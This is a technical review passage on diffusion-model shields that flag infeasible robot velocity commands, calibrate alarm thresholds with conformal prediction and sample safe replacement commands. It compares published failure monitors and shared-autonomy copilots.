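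The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Graham and colleagues' method beat the strongest earlier one on 13 of 15 pairs of image datasets. For example, with a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, it detected photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 97.9%.

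On the same pair, squared error alone scored 40.2%, worse than guessing, and LPIPS alone scored 98.5%. Squared error probably did badly because house numbers are simple pictures, which even an unsuitable model can rebuild with small pixel errors. This matters for a command shield, which has no equivalent of LPIPS and relies on the squared error between lists of numbers, although each of those numbers carries far more meaning than a pixel does.

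The method also detected subtle differences poorly. A model trained on house numbers distinguished them from their mirror images with an AUROC of only 61.6%, and from upside-down copies with 58.2%. Infeasible commands can differ from feasible ones just as subtly, as the reversed paths in *CMP* do.

Standardising the error at each noise level, as Graham and colleagues did, would help with the step into the hole. Safe steps all have similar errors at ᾱ = 0.9, so the infeasible step's error is about seven standard deviations above their average. At ᾱ = 0.1 it is only about one and a half below. The average of the two standardised errors is clearly positive, which correctly ranks the infeasible step as less familiar than the average safe step.

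Their full procedure would need 50,500 runs of the network per image with the original sampler. A faster sampler reduced this to 5,050. Using 13 starting levels instead of 100 reduced it further to 637, but lowered AUROC by an average of 1.5 points. They still considered it poorly suited to self-driving cars, which need an answer in real time. Commands are much smaller than images and need a much smaller network, but a shield that checks fifty commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each.

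A mask can also hide part of an input, in place of noise. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers half of each image with a checkerboard mask and has the diffusion model fill in the missing squares. It repeats this ten times, swapping the covered and uncovered squares each time, and takes the median error so that one unusually good or bad reconstruction does not decide the result. Mask size presents the same problem as noise level, because the reconstruction has little to do with the original if the mask covers too much.

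A shield could do the same with a command by hiding the turning rate, keeping the forward speed, and having the model propose turning rates that go with that speed. At 3.9 m/s on ground with a friction coefficient of 1, a well-trained model should propose at most about 2.5 rad/s, so a request for 5.7 rad/s would stand out even though each number is feasible separately. There appears to be no published test of this method on commands.

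Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the procedure to a list of 720 numbers describing each picture instead of to its pixels. An existing image-recognition network produces the list, and a fairly simple diffusion network adds noise to it and then removes the noise. With a model trained on the same small photographs of animals and vehicles, this improved average AUROC by 9.1% over the best pixel-based method in their comparison. Robot commands are much more like these lists than like photographs, so the result is some evidence that the method does not depend on images.

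However, cosine similarity, one of their scores, would be a poor choice for commands because it compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. A command to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s has the same direction as one at 10 m/s.

### Controllers that score their own actions

Experiments on robots have mostly used reconstruction error for a different purpose, to predict when the robot is about to fail. In these experiments, the controller is itself a diffusion model that generates actions. A monitor uses the same model to compute the reconstruction error of the actions just generated, and predicts failure if the error is high.

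*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared several such scores. In the main simulated test, two mobile robot arms had 24 seconds to close a box with three lids. The controller succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in its training demonstrations and in 41% with boxes of other sizes. At each decision, the monitor drew 256 short action sequences from the controller, added noise to them, and had the same controller remove it. The monitor added up the scores over the run and raised an alarm when the total exceeded the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful runs.

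Full reverse sampling, modelled on the method of Graham and colleagues, detected 37% of the failures and raised false alarms in 4% of the successful runs, for an overall accuracy of 76%. The training loss detected all the failures and raised false alarms in 9% of the successful runs, for an overall accuracy of 94%. The team's own method, STAC, reached 96%. It measures how much the controller's plan for the next few moments changes from one decision to the next, since a failing controller tends to switch erratically between plans.

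This is the best direct comparison of the two scores on a robot task, and the one that needs less computation did better. The comparison is confounded, though, because full sampling started from four fairly light noise levels while the training loss used ten levels drawn from the whole range. The advantage may also depend on the task. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, which it could do in many different ways, only STAC scored above 90% on the average of two rates, the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it correctly left unflagged.

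Three other monitors in the study compared only the robot's observations, not its actions, with those from successful runs. All three flagged every successful run with an unusual box. They correctly detected that the box was unfamiliar, but that did not mean the robot would fail.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) use a similar test of the training loss in *Diff-DAgger*, where a robot arm asks an expert for help when the loss is high. The monitor averages the loss over 512 random combinations of noise and noise level, and usually asks for help only after two high averages in a row. The team trained controllers that succeeded about half the time and ran each through 100 simulated attempts. The monitor flagged 88% of failures at stacking cubes, 83% at pushing a block and 68% at plugging in a charger. It left alone 77%, 92% and 82% of the successful attempts, respectively.

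In another version of the pushing task, the controller learned from two experts who turned the block in opposite directions. A common alternative to using the training loss is to train five controllers and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but here disagreement might only mean that both directions work. That method caught 29% of the failures. The training loss, with a looser threshold than in the one-expert version, caught all of them but also flagged 48% of the successes. Lee and colleagues also trained their network to predict a mixture of the noise and the clean action, which weights the noise levels differently again, so the training loss is not quite the same score in the two studies.

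### Why scoring an outside command is a different test

When a controller scores an action it has just generated, it uses the same distribution that the action came from. In the speed example, a controller that draws its own speeds from the feasible Gaussian gives them an average score of 0.20 at ᾱ = 0.5. If an unfamiliar state shifts the network's whole distribution up by 3 m/s, the speeds it draws are far too high, but their average score is still 0.20 because the distribution used to score them has shifted too. The score rises only if the network generates actions in the unfamiliar state that it then fails to reconstruct. The experiments show that this happens often enough to be useful, but a controller can also generate wrong actions and reconstruct them as well as it would correct ones.

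*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure on real robot arms. One of the monitors it compared used a network other than a diffusion model to score how unusual the controller's actions were. This monitor raised few false alarms but often gave no warning when an obstacle remained in the arm's path. It still scored the actions as normal, even though the surroundings had made them unsafe.

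A shield scores commands from a joystick or planner, which may not resemble those in the shield's own distribution. This makes its task easier in that the sender's confidence doesn't affect the score, so a command 2 m/s above the mean scores 2.60 regardless. But the task is also harder because the shield must reliably estimate which commands are feasible in the current state. If the state is unfamiliar to its network, it may flag good commands or pass bad ones. High scores on a controller's own actions are evidence that reconstruction error can reveal an unfamiliar state, but they provide little evidence about whether it can separate good commands from bad ones in a familiar state.

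A shield also has to judge each command before sending it, so it cannot wait for evidence to build up. Agia and colleagues instead added up scores over a whole run, and their training-loss monitor took 14.5 seconds on average to raise an alarm on boxes of unusual size.

One variant in their study is closer to a shield. It scored the controller's latest actions against the robot's state at the previous decision, so the actions came from a different distribution from the one used to judge them. With this change, the accuracy of full reverse sampling rose from 76% to 95%, but that of the training loss fell from 94% to 86% because the monitor now raised false alarms in 63% of the successful runs with unusual boxes. Since the change reversed the ranking of the two scores, a shield's designers would have to compare them again on commands.

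### Scores based on the predicted noise

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DOSE3*, did score data from outside the model. They used recorded movements of cars and handled objects, each a sequence of 128 positions and orientations. Their score uses the network's predicted noise without comparing it with the noise actually added. The predicted noise should look like ordinary random noise for familiar inputs and be skewed for unfamiliar ones. In the speed example at ᾱ = 0.5, the predicted noise averages 0.4 for the ordinary command and 1.6 for the extreme one, because the denoiser treats most of the excess speed as noise.

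The system adds noise to a recording at every noise level and summarises the diffusion model's predictions in 24 statistics, such as their averages and mean squares for each axis of rotation. It then fits a simple density model to these statistics for familiar recordings, and flags any new recording whose density is lower than that of 95% of the familiar ones. With a diffusion model trained on one driving dataset, AUROC was between 90% and 100% for every pairing of two driving datasets and one dataset of object movements. It stayed above 91% with five noise levels instead of 30. But with a diffusion model trained on the other driving dataset, which had less varied routes, AUROC for one pairing fell to 12%, far worse than guessing.

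These results show that the approach can work on movement data, but distinguishing one dataset from another is easier than finding the limits of what a controller can do. The system also divides each recording's positions by their largest value, which preserves the shape of a path but removes its size. For recordings of equal duration, a path at 1 m/s then looks the same as one of the same shape at 10 m/s. A command shield would have to keep speeds in their original scale.

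Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Diffusion Priors for High-Fidelity and Versatile Quadruped Locomotion*, come closest to the walking robots that a command shield would protect. Their system, Diff-CAST, uses the error as a reward while a quadruped learns to walk. The network receives the velocity command, a noisy version of the robot's movement from one moment to the next, and a label saying whether the movement came from recorded animal-like motion or from the robot in training. The system computes the error twice, once with each label, and calls the results *L*⁺ and *L*⁻. The reward is

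exp(−*L*⁺) / (exp(−*L*⁺) + exp(−*L*⁻))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and is above one half if the "recorded motion" label gives the smaller error. The command is only an input here, so the system scores how well a movement suits the command and never whether the command itself is feasible. Nor does the diffusion model run on the finished robot.

Comparing two errors could still help a shield if its designers kept the failed trials. They could train the network on both outcomes, with a label for each, and flag a command if the "failed" label gives the smaller error. In the example of the hole, suppose all the failures are steps to 0. Even at ᾱ = 0.1, where the single error ranked the commands wrongly, the step into the hole has an error of 0.09 with the "feasible" label and 0 with the "failed" label. A safe step has errors of 0.90 and 1, respectively. Both comparisons are correct, although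 the margin for the safe step is small. But this method needs the same failed trials as the classifier of Ye and colleagues, and that classifier has no noise to average over.

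## Setting the alarm threshold

The simplest way to choose the shield's threshold is to take a high quantile of the scores on held-out feasible commands. With 1,000 held-out commands and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. In the speed example at ᾱ = 0.5, with enough noise draws to average out the randomness, the threshold is about 1.10. The shield then flags any command more than 1.29 m/s from the mean, which includes 1% of feasible commands.

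The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so a shield that makes 50 checks a second, or 3,000 a minute, raises 30 false alarms a minute on average. Their distribution across runs depends on how the commands vary. If the scores were independent from one check to the next, nearly every 15-second run would contain a false alarm. If an operator held one command throughout each run and its score barely changed, 99% of runs would have no false alarm and the other 1% would each be one long alarm. The per-check rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use it alone to predict how many runs the shield will disturb.

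### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing thresholds with a known error rate, avoids this problem if it treats each run as a single measurement. Engineers collect successful runs in which the shield computes scores but does not intervene, and they record the highest score in each run. With *n* runs and a target false-alarm rate *δ*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest of these maxima, where

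*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 successful runs and a 5% target, *k* = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum.

This works because the maximum score of a new successful run from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%, or less if there are ties. This holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or how the scores within a run depend on each other.

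A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19, so its threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and a single odd run can set it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces the effect of brief spikes by smoothing the scores over 50 readings before taking the maximum. At 50 checks a second, that window would span one second, which is too slow for a shield.

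The "+ 1" in the formula also matters for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile instead and calls the resulting level approximate. With 20 runs, the plain 95% quantile of the maxima is the 19th smallest, and the false-alarm rate is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. Even with the correction, 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For a particular set of 99 runs, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

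The bound applies to runs of the same length as the calibration runs. At a rate of 5% per 15-second run, a robot in continuous use would have a false alarm in about one run every five minutes. Reducing this to one run an hour means a target rate of 1 in 240, which requires at least 239 successful calibration runs, or about an hour of walking.

### Missed dangers

This bound limits false alarms on new runs like the calibration runs, but not how many dangerous commands the shield misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the conformal guarantee holds whatever score the engineers choose, even a useless one. A shield that scored commands with random numbers would meet the 5% target and miss about 95% of the dangerous runs. Similarly, the step into the hole scores lower than a safe step at ᾱ = 0.1, so any threshold high enough to pass most safe steps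 will almost always pass the dangerous one too.

Engineers can bound the rate of missed failures if they have failed runs. They take 99 runs that ended in a fall, record the highest score in each while there was still time to intervene, and use the fifth-lowest of these scores as the threshold. By the same ranking argument, a new failed run has a 5% chance of staying at or below it. A command shield's designers can use the failed trials they left out of the training data. The bound covers only failures like the ones collected. If this threshold is lower than the one from the successful runs, no single threshold meets both targets, and the designers need a better score.

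### FIPER and its false alarms

Collecting failures on physical robots is dangerous, so most monitors rely only on successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tests one such monitor, FIPER, on controllers that generate short sequences of actions by diffusion or a related method.

FIPER adds up two scores separately over a window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. For the first score, a network with fixed random weights converts the robot's encoded observations into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on successful runs, predicts that list. The score is the prediction error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. The second score is based on the entropy of the planned positions at each future step, across 30 to 256 action sequences that the controller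 generates for the same observation. The entropy is low when the sequences fall into a few clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and high when they are scattered.

The team calibrated with 50 successful runs on each of three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped block) and 10 on each of two real-world tasks (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). The 1,540 test runs included many with unusual block sizes, target positions or starting poses. The team compared its score with four others. STAC is the plan-consistency score of Agia and colleagues, and logpZO is a flow-based score from a monitor called FAIL-Detect. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest cluster of familiar ones, and RND-A applies the two-network method to actions.

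The table gives averages over the five tasks. Accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Alarm time is a fraction of the maximum run length and counts only the failures caught.

| Method | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 61% | 0.09 |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 69% | 0.35 |
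| RND-A | 43% | 20% | 62% | 0.34 |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 68% | 0.42 |
| FIPER, observations only | 89% | 55% | 67% | 0.18 |
| FIPER, actions only | 92% | 44% | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER, both | 92% | 35% | 78% | 0.30 |

PCA-kmeans raised the earliest alarms, but mainly because it flagged most runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a low detection time this way without being useful. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% on sorting to 96% on pushing the chair. Requiring both scores to agree helped. When either score alone could raise the alarm, FIPER caught every failure but flagged 95% of the successes.

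A false-alarm rate of 35% is still far above the targets of 1% to 10%, mainly because FIPER's best results used a threshold set separately for each time step, to which the conformal bound doesn't apply. With a constant conformal threshold, FIPER flagged 13% of successes and caught 59% of failures. With a conformal threshold that varied over the run, it flagged 16% of successes and caught 72% of failures. Both false-alarm rates are more than twice the average target of 5.5%.

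Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to the unusual test runs, which the bound does not cover. They also trained the first score on the calibration runs, although the proof requires separate data, and they suggest that using separate data might help. On the real tasks, ten runs were also too few to support any target below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The team chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so every row of the table is probably somewhat optimistic.

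A command shield could also require two scores to agree. But when a person holds the joystick, it can't use the entropy score, because that score needs a batch of alternative commands and the shield receives only one.

### A likelihood-ratio test during sampling

A calibrated threshold can also control how a diffusion model generates an action. In *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, Sun and Cheng (2026) trained a controller whose network has two outputs. They trained the "background" output on all the recorded actions, and the "good" output on only the 20% that a separate network scored highest relative to what is usual in the same state.

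At each of the 50 denoising steps, the two outputs propose Gaussian distributions for the next, slightly less noisy action. The distributions have the same variance *σ*² but different means, *μ*_b for background and *μ*_g for good. After drawing the next action *a*, the sampler adds this quantity to a running total:

(‖*a* − *μ*_b‖² − ‖*a* − *μ*_g‖²) / 2*σ*²

This is the log ratio of the probability densities of *a* under the good and background proposals, and it is positive when *a* is closer to the good mean. The sampler follows the background output while the total is well below a threshold, and moves smoothly towards the good output as the total passes the threshold.

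Sun and Cheng set the threshold by running the sampler 3,000 to 5,000 times on held-out states and taking a quantile of the final totals. The chosen level limits how often the sampler switches to the good output when the background output is correct, but it does not limit dangerous actions. Their finite-sample bound implies that, with 3,000 runs, the true rate of these unnecessary switches is at most about 2.5 percentage points above the chosen level, with 95% confidence.

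They compared the likelihood-ratio test with a common alternative that pushes each action towards a higher estimated reward. They used six datasets from three simulated robots, and ran each method at its highest-reward setting. On the three datasets with the most varied recordings, 0.4–2% of actions under the test were unlike those recorded in similar states, compared with 4–13% under the alternative, but the reward was 7–16% lower. On one of the other datasets, from a two-legged walker, the test did worse on both measures, with 10.8% unusual actions compared with 5.3%, and 75% less reward.

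Sun and Cheng report that the rate of unjustified switches closely followed the chosen level. In a stress test in the extended version, *LRT-Diffusion* (2025), however, the measured rate was only 0.05% at a chosen level of 10%, so the threshold was far stricter than that level required. When the team tripled the standard deviation of the background noise without recalibrating, the rate rose to 14.9% and the reward fell by about 80%. A shield has the same weakness, so its designers would need to recalibrate it whenever they changed the network, the noise levels or the number of noise draws.

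The same ratio could compare the "feasible" and "failed" labels from the previous section. The level would then limit how often the shield flagged feasible commands.

### When deployment differs from calibration

The conformal bound assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Independent runs with the same robot, ground and operator satisfy this. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists things that violate this assumption in practice, including changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift. Taking one maximum per run deals with the correlation between neighbouring readings, but not with changes between runs.

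When a walking robot moves onto unfamiliar terrain such as gravel, the new sensor readings may raise the score of every command even if the controller is coping well. Engineers often reuse a threshold anyway because they cannot calibrate on conditions they haven't met. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies thresholds from known tasks to new ones and reports that successful runs had similar scores on both. This is encouraging for the tasks tested but may not hold for others.

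An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. In the speed example, the shield passes every command up to 1.29 m/s above the mean, so an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it. The attacker can also trigger the fallback by sending harmless but unusual commands, and calibration on ordinary runs does not limit either attack.

The shield's first intervention also breaks the assumption. Until then, a shielded run is identical to one in which the shield only monitors, so the bound on the chance of any false alarm still holds. Afterwards, the robot is following the shield's command instead of the operator's, and the operator may push the joystick harder to compensate. The calibration runs don't include such interventions or reactions to them, so the bound doesn't limit further false alarms in the same run.

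### Adapting the threshold to the state

A constant threshold is too loose in some situations if scores vary a lot between them. *Foresight* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over the run:

threshold at time *t* = *μ*ₜ + *q* *σ*ₜ

Here *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and spread of the scores at time *t* in successful runs. For each calibration run, the monitor finds the largest excess over the mean, measured in units of the spread, and sets *q* to a quantile of these values. Römer and colleagues warn that such thresholds rely on a regular sequence of events, so a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt may look abnormal.

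A robot that follows a joystick has no regular sequence, so a shield would have to estimate the mean and spread of the scores from the robot's state instead of the time. Suppose feasible commands score 0.1 ± 0.02 when the robot stands and 0.4 ± 0.1 when it runs. A constant threshold of 0.7 would suit running, but it would pass a command that scores 0.6 from a standstill, which a state-dependent threshold would flag because the score is 25 times the usual spread above the mean.

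The 5% bound would still be an average over all runs. If a quarter of the runs were on gravel, the shield could raise false alarms in 20% of those and in none of the others. Calibrating separately gives each kind of ground its own bound, but a 5% target then requires at least 19 runs on each kind and a reliable way to recognise the ground.

### The cost of each error

The right target for the false-alarm rate depends on how common dangerous commands are. If one run in a hundred contains a dangerous command and the shield catches every one, about five of every six runs with an alarm are harmless at a 5% false-alarm rate.

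The right threshold also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Römer and colleagues argue that early warnings may justify extra false alarms in surgery or in assembly work beside people. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often not dangerous, but a person has to check every alarm.

For a legged robot, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the shield responds. Lowering the commanded speed from 1.4 m/s to 1.2 m/s does little harm, so the shield can do it often. But if an emergency stop makes the robot fall 5% of the time, stopping reduces falls only when the original command had more than a 5% chance of causing one. The shield would need a classifier like that of Ye and colleagues to make this comparison, because a reconstruction error is not a probability of failure.

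## Sampling a safe replacement command

When the shield flags a command, it has to send the controller a replacement, which should be both feasible and close to what the operator asked for. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls these aims conformity and fidelity, and shows that increasing one usually reduces the other. In the speed example, feasible speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and the shield flags anything more than 1.29 m/s from the mean. Suppose the operator asks for 2 m/s above the mean.

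### Clamping to a fixed range

The simplest method, clipping, needs no diffusion model. The designers set a lower and an upper limit for each number in the command, and the shield moves any number outside that range to the nearest limit. With an upper limit of 1.29 m/s, the request for 2.0 m/s always becomes 1.29 m/s. This keeps the direction of travel and as much of the speed as the limit allows. Many planners already clip their commands. The standard planner described in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* computes forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate from the target's position, then clips each one separately.

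Clamping limits each part of a command separately, so it fails when the feasible range of one part depends on another, as with speed and turning rate. Limits of 3.9 m/s and 5.7 rad/s still allow a command for both at once, which is impossible, and tighter limits rule out some feasible runs or spins. Fixed limits also don't change with the robot's state. The range of the controller's training commands is a convenient choice of limits, but it can be too narrow. The quadruped in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* followed commands beyond its training distribution, which such a clamp would have reduced unnecessarily.

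Engineers who have a formula for the limit can clamp a command to it, for instance by lowering the turning rate until speed times turning rate equals *μg*. This may be enough for a command with three numbers. Sampling is more attractive for commands like the 24 numbers in *CMP*, where nobody can write such a formula.

### Drawing fresh samples

The shield can ignore the request and draw a new command from the diffusion model, conditioned on the robot's current state. The new command is as typical of the feasible data as the model can make it, but it doesn't depend on the request. In the speed example, the new commands have a mean of 0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s whether the operator asked for +2 m/s or −2 m/s.

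Drawing many samples and sending the one nearest the request recovers some of the operator's intent. For the request of 2.0, the nearest of 10 samples is on average 0.77 m/s above the mean, the nearest of 100 is 1.25, and the nearest of 1,000 is 1.62. But the nearest of 100 exceeds the 1.29 m/s threshold 39% of the time, and the nearest of 1,000 almost always does. This method favours the model's rarest outputs, where its mistakes are likely to be. The shield should therefore score all the samples and choose the nearest one that passes. With enough draws, that sample approaches 1.29 m/s, the same answer as the clamp.

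Samples are less likely to land near the requested command as the number of coordinates grows. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, about one sample in 18 would fall within half a standard deviation of the average command in every coordinate when commands have three coordinates. With 24 coordinates, about one in 10 billion would. The coordinates of real commands depend on each other, so the true odds are better, but the nearest of 100 samples may still be far from the requested command.

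Which command is nearest also depends on the units. Suppose the operator asks for 3.9 m/s and 5.7 rad/s, and friction limits the product of the two to 9.8 m/s². If speed is measured in metres per second, the nearest feasible command is about 2.0 m/s at 4.9 rad/s, which nearly halves the speed. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, it is about 3.7 m/s at 2.6 rad/s, which more than halves the turn rate. An operator who was steering around a person would much prefer to keep the turn, so the designers have to decide how much each coordinate matters.

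### Adding noise to the request and removing it

Partial noising starts from the requested command instead of pure noise. The computation is the same as the full reverse sampling used for detection, except that the shield now sends the result as the replacement command.

For an ideal sampler in the speed example, the replacement for a request *x* has mean

ᾱ*s*²*x* / (ᾱ*s*² + 1 − ᾱ)

At ᾱ = 0.5 this is 0.2*x*, so a request of 2.0 m/s produces samples with a mean of 0.4 m/s. Their variance is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from the added noise and 0.20 from the random draws during sampling, so the standard deviation is 0.49. About 96% of the samples are within the 1.29 m/s threshold, but on average the replacement removes four fifths of the extra speed the operator wanted. At ᾱ = 0.9 the standard deviation is 0.36 and the mean is 1.38, which is much closer to the request but still outside most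 of the feasible data. Only about 40% of these samples are within the threshold.

Sampling also shrinks feasible requests. A request of 0.5 m/s becomes 0.1 m/s on average at ᾱ = 0.5, and 0.35 m/s with the lighter noise. Resampling every command would therefore slow the robot down even when its requests were feasible, so detection should come first.

Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, prove a result for a closely related sampler that makes the trade-off easier to see. The sampler's output follows the model's distribution multiplied by a bell curve. For the noise used here, the curve's width is √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ), which is 1 m/s at ᾱ = 0.5 and 0.33 m/s at ᾱ = 0.9. The curve is centred on the request plus a random shift whose typical size equals that width.

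When the safe options are separate, the random shift can produce one that is farther from the request than necessary. For example, if the robot can step to −1 or +1 but not into the hole at 0, and the request is −0.2, the closest safe step is −1. With an ideal sampler, partial noising still returns +1 about 28% of the time at ᾱ = 0.9 and about 44% at ᾱ = 0.5.

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBack*, also object that fresh noise can push the result into an unwanted mode (a separate cluster of options). Their method adds no noise. It treats the person's input as an already noisy version of a good action, then follows the deterministic path from that noise level to a clean action. A second network learns to jump to the end of the path in one pass. In the speed example, an ideal version with a window of 1 m/s would turn a request of 2.0 into 0.89 every time, and in the hole example it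 would never change sides. It still shrinks feasible requests, from 0.5 to 0.22, so it needs a detector as much as partial noising does.

### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Yoneda and colleagues developed partial noising for shared autonomy, in which a person (the pilot) and a program (the copilot) control a machine together. They trained a diffusion model on the actions of expert controllers in successful runs, without showing it the goal of each run. At each time step, the copilot noised the pilot's action, denoised it given the current state, and executed the result. The only setting was *γ*, the share of the model's 50 noise steps to apply, which is different from ᾱ. The noise schedule is S-shaped, so the early steps add little noise and *γ* = 0.4 adds less than one might expect.

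Three of the tasks have full tables of results. In Lunar Lander, the pilot lands a simulated spacecraft on a pad. In Lunar Reacher, the spacecraft has to reach a region above the ground, and in Block Pushing, a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones. The simulated pilots were experts whose actions had been corrupted. The noisy pilot took a random action 30% of the time in Lunar Lander and 60% of the time in the other two tasks. The laggy pilot repeated its last action 85% of the time in the two spacecraft tasks and 60% of the time in Block Pushing.

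The table gives success rates over 300 runs per entry. Partial noising used *γ* = 0.4 for the spacecraft and *γ* = 0.2 for the block. The last column gives results for *γ* = 1, which erases the pilot's action and amounts to drawing a fresh sample.

| Task | Pilot | No copilot | Partial noising | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | noisy | 21% | 68% | 29% |
| Lunar Lander | laggy | 21% | 75% | 26% |
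| Lunar Lander | expert | 78% | 79% | 29% |
| Lunar Reacher | noisy | 14% | 45% | 31% |
| Lunar Reacher | laggy | 31% | 55% | 31% |
| Block Pushing | noisy | 62% | 76% | 53% |
| Block Pushing | laggy | 42% | 74% | 53% |
| Block Pushing | expert | 99% | 95% | 51% |

Fresh samples pushed the block to the correct zone about half the time for every pilot, as expected when the model has learned two zones and has no information about which one the pilot wants. The expert's drop from 99% to 95% is small, but it is the same problem as in the speed example, where feasible requests were shrunk, and a detector might have avoided it.

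With the noisy pilot in Lunar Lander, 28% of runs ended in a crash or out of bounds without help, 8% with partial noising, and 18% with fresh samples. Surprisingly, the most typical actions were not the safest. One possible reason is that the copilot draws each action independently, so consecutive fresh samples can steer toward different landing sites.

Seventeen people also flew both spacecraft tasks, with ten test runs each per condition. With the copilot, their success rate in Lunar Lander rose from 2% to 32% and their crash rate fell from 98% to 61%. In Lunar Reacher, success rose from 17% to 35%. Another 14 people used a joystick controller to place a disk on one of two posts with a real robot arm. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100% and reduced the number of steps they took by about a third. They rated the copilot higher on every quality except responsiveness. Yoneda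 and colleagues think responsiveness was the exception because the copilot strongly corrected unreasonable inputs, so people felt it was overriding them.

These results are good evidence that partial noising can correct a bad input without knowing the pilot's goal, but weaker evidence for a command shield. The copilot corrected low-level actions and had no detector, and nothing checked its output before execution. The method also assumes that the demonstrations include what the pilot wants to do, and it has no way to handle states unlike those demonstrated. A 61% crash rate is also far from safe, even if the pilots were very bad at the game.

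*FlashBack* compares the deterministic version with partial noising on Lunar Lander, using its own set of simulated pilots. Success rose from 56% to 85% with a noisy pilot and from 76% to 88% with a laggy one, but fell from 93% to 80% with a pilot whose actions were all too weak. Sun and colleagues tried partial noising with ten noise schedules on a harder task, plugging in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance, and it never succeeded. They were testing their own method against this older one, but the result suggests that the noise level needs careful tuning for each task.

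### Steering toward the request

Steering, usually called guidance, starts from pure noise and adds a small push toward the request at every denoising step. The push comes from the gradient of a loss, such as the squared distance between the request and the model's current estimate of the clean command. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) lists several recent systems that steer a diffusion model toward a pilot's commands this way, but adds that they are of limited use without a robust expert to learn from.

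Ideal steering applies the same kind of window as partial noising but leaves out the random shift. With a window of 0.5 m/s, the request of 2.0 gives samples with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and 79% pass the threshold. Narrowing the window to 0.25 m/s raises the mean to 1.6, but only 8% pass. Stronger steering, which uses a narrower window, keeps more of the request but eventually makes the replacement nearly as extreme as the command the shield rejected.

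In practice, steering is only approximate because the sampler must compute the push before the final command exists. It uses its running estimate instead, which can be an average of two safe options, like the step into the hole. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the gradient at such a point may lead toward neither option. By their analysis, the problem is milder for squared distance to a request, because the gradient at the average then equals the average gradient. This holds only to first order, for gentle steering. A strong push toward the hole at 0 can still move the sample off both safe steps.

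Steering can also be too weak to work. *BeyondMimic* (2025), which steers a diffusion model that controls a humanoid, reports that the model often stays trapped in its current mode when the target skill is too far away.

### When the nearest option is blocked

Changing sides is necessary when the side nearest the request is blocked, though it has looked like a fault so far. *CS-Pi* tests this case in isolation. The policy is a flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, trained on points in a plane that form two equal clusters 2.4 units apart. An unsafe disk of radius 0.55 covers the left cluster. Of 500 initial draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster, and each method had to turn these into safe actions.

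All the methods did so, but they put the actions in different places. Rejection sampling, which redraws from pure noise until a draw is safe, moved 92.5% of the blocked draws to the surviving cluster. *CS-Pi* moved 85.9% there. Projection, which moves a draw to the nearest safe point, moved none of them to that cluster.

Projection always moves an unsafe action to the edge of the disk, because every point inside the disk is at most 0.55 units from the edge and the other cluster is much further away. Projected actions are safe, but the median one was about 35 times less probable under the policy than an ordinary draw. Rejection avoids this problem because each redraw starts from pure noise and has about an even chance of landing in either cluster.

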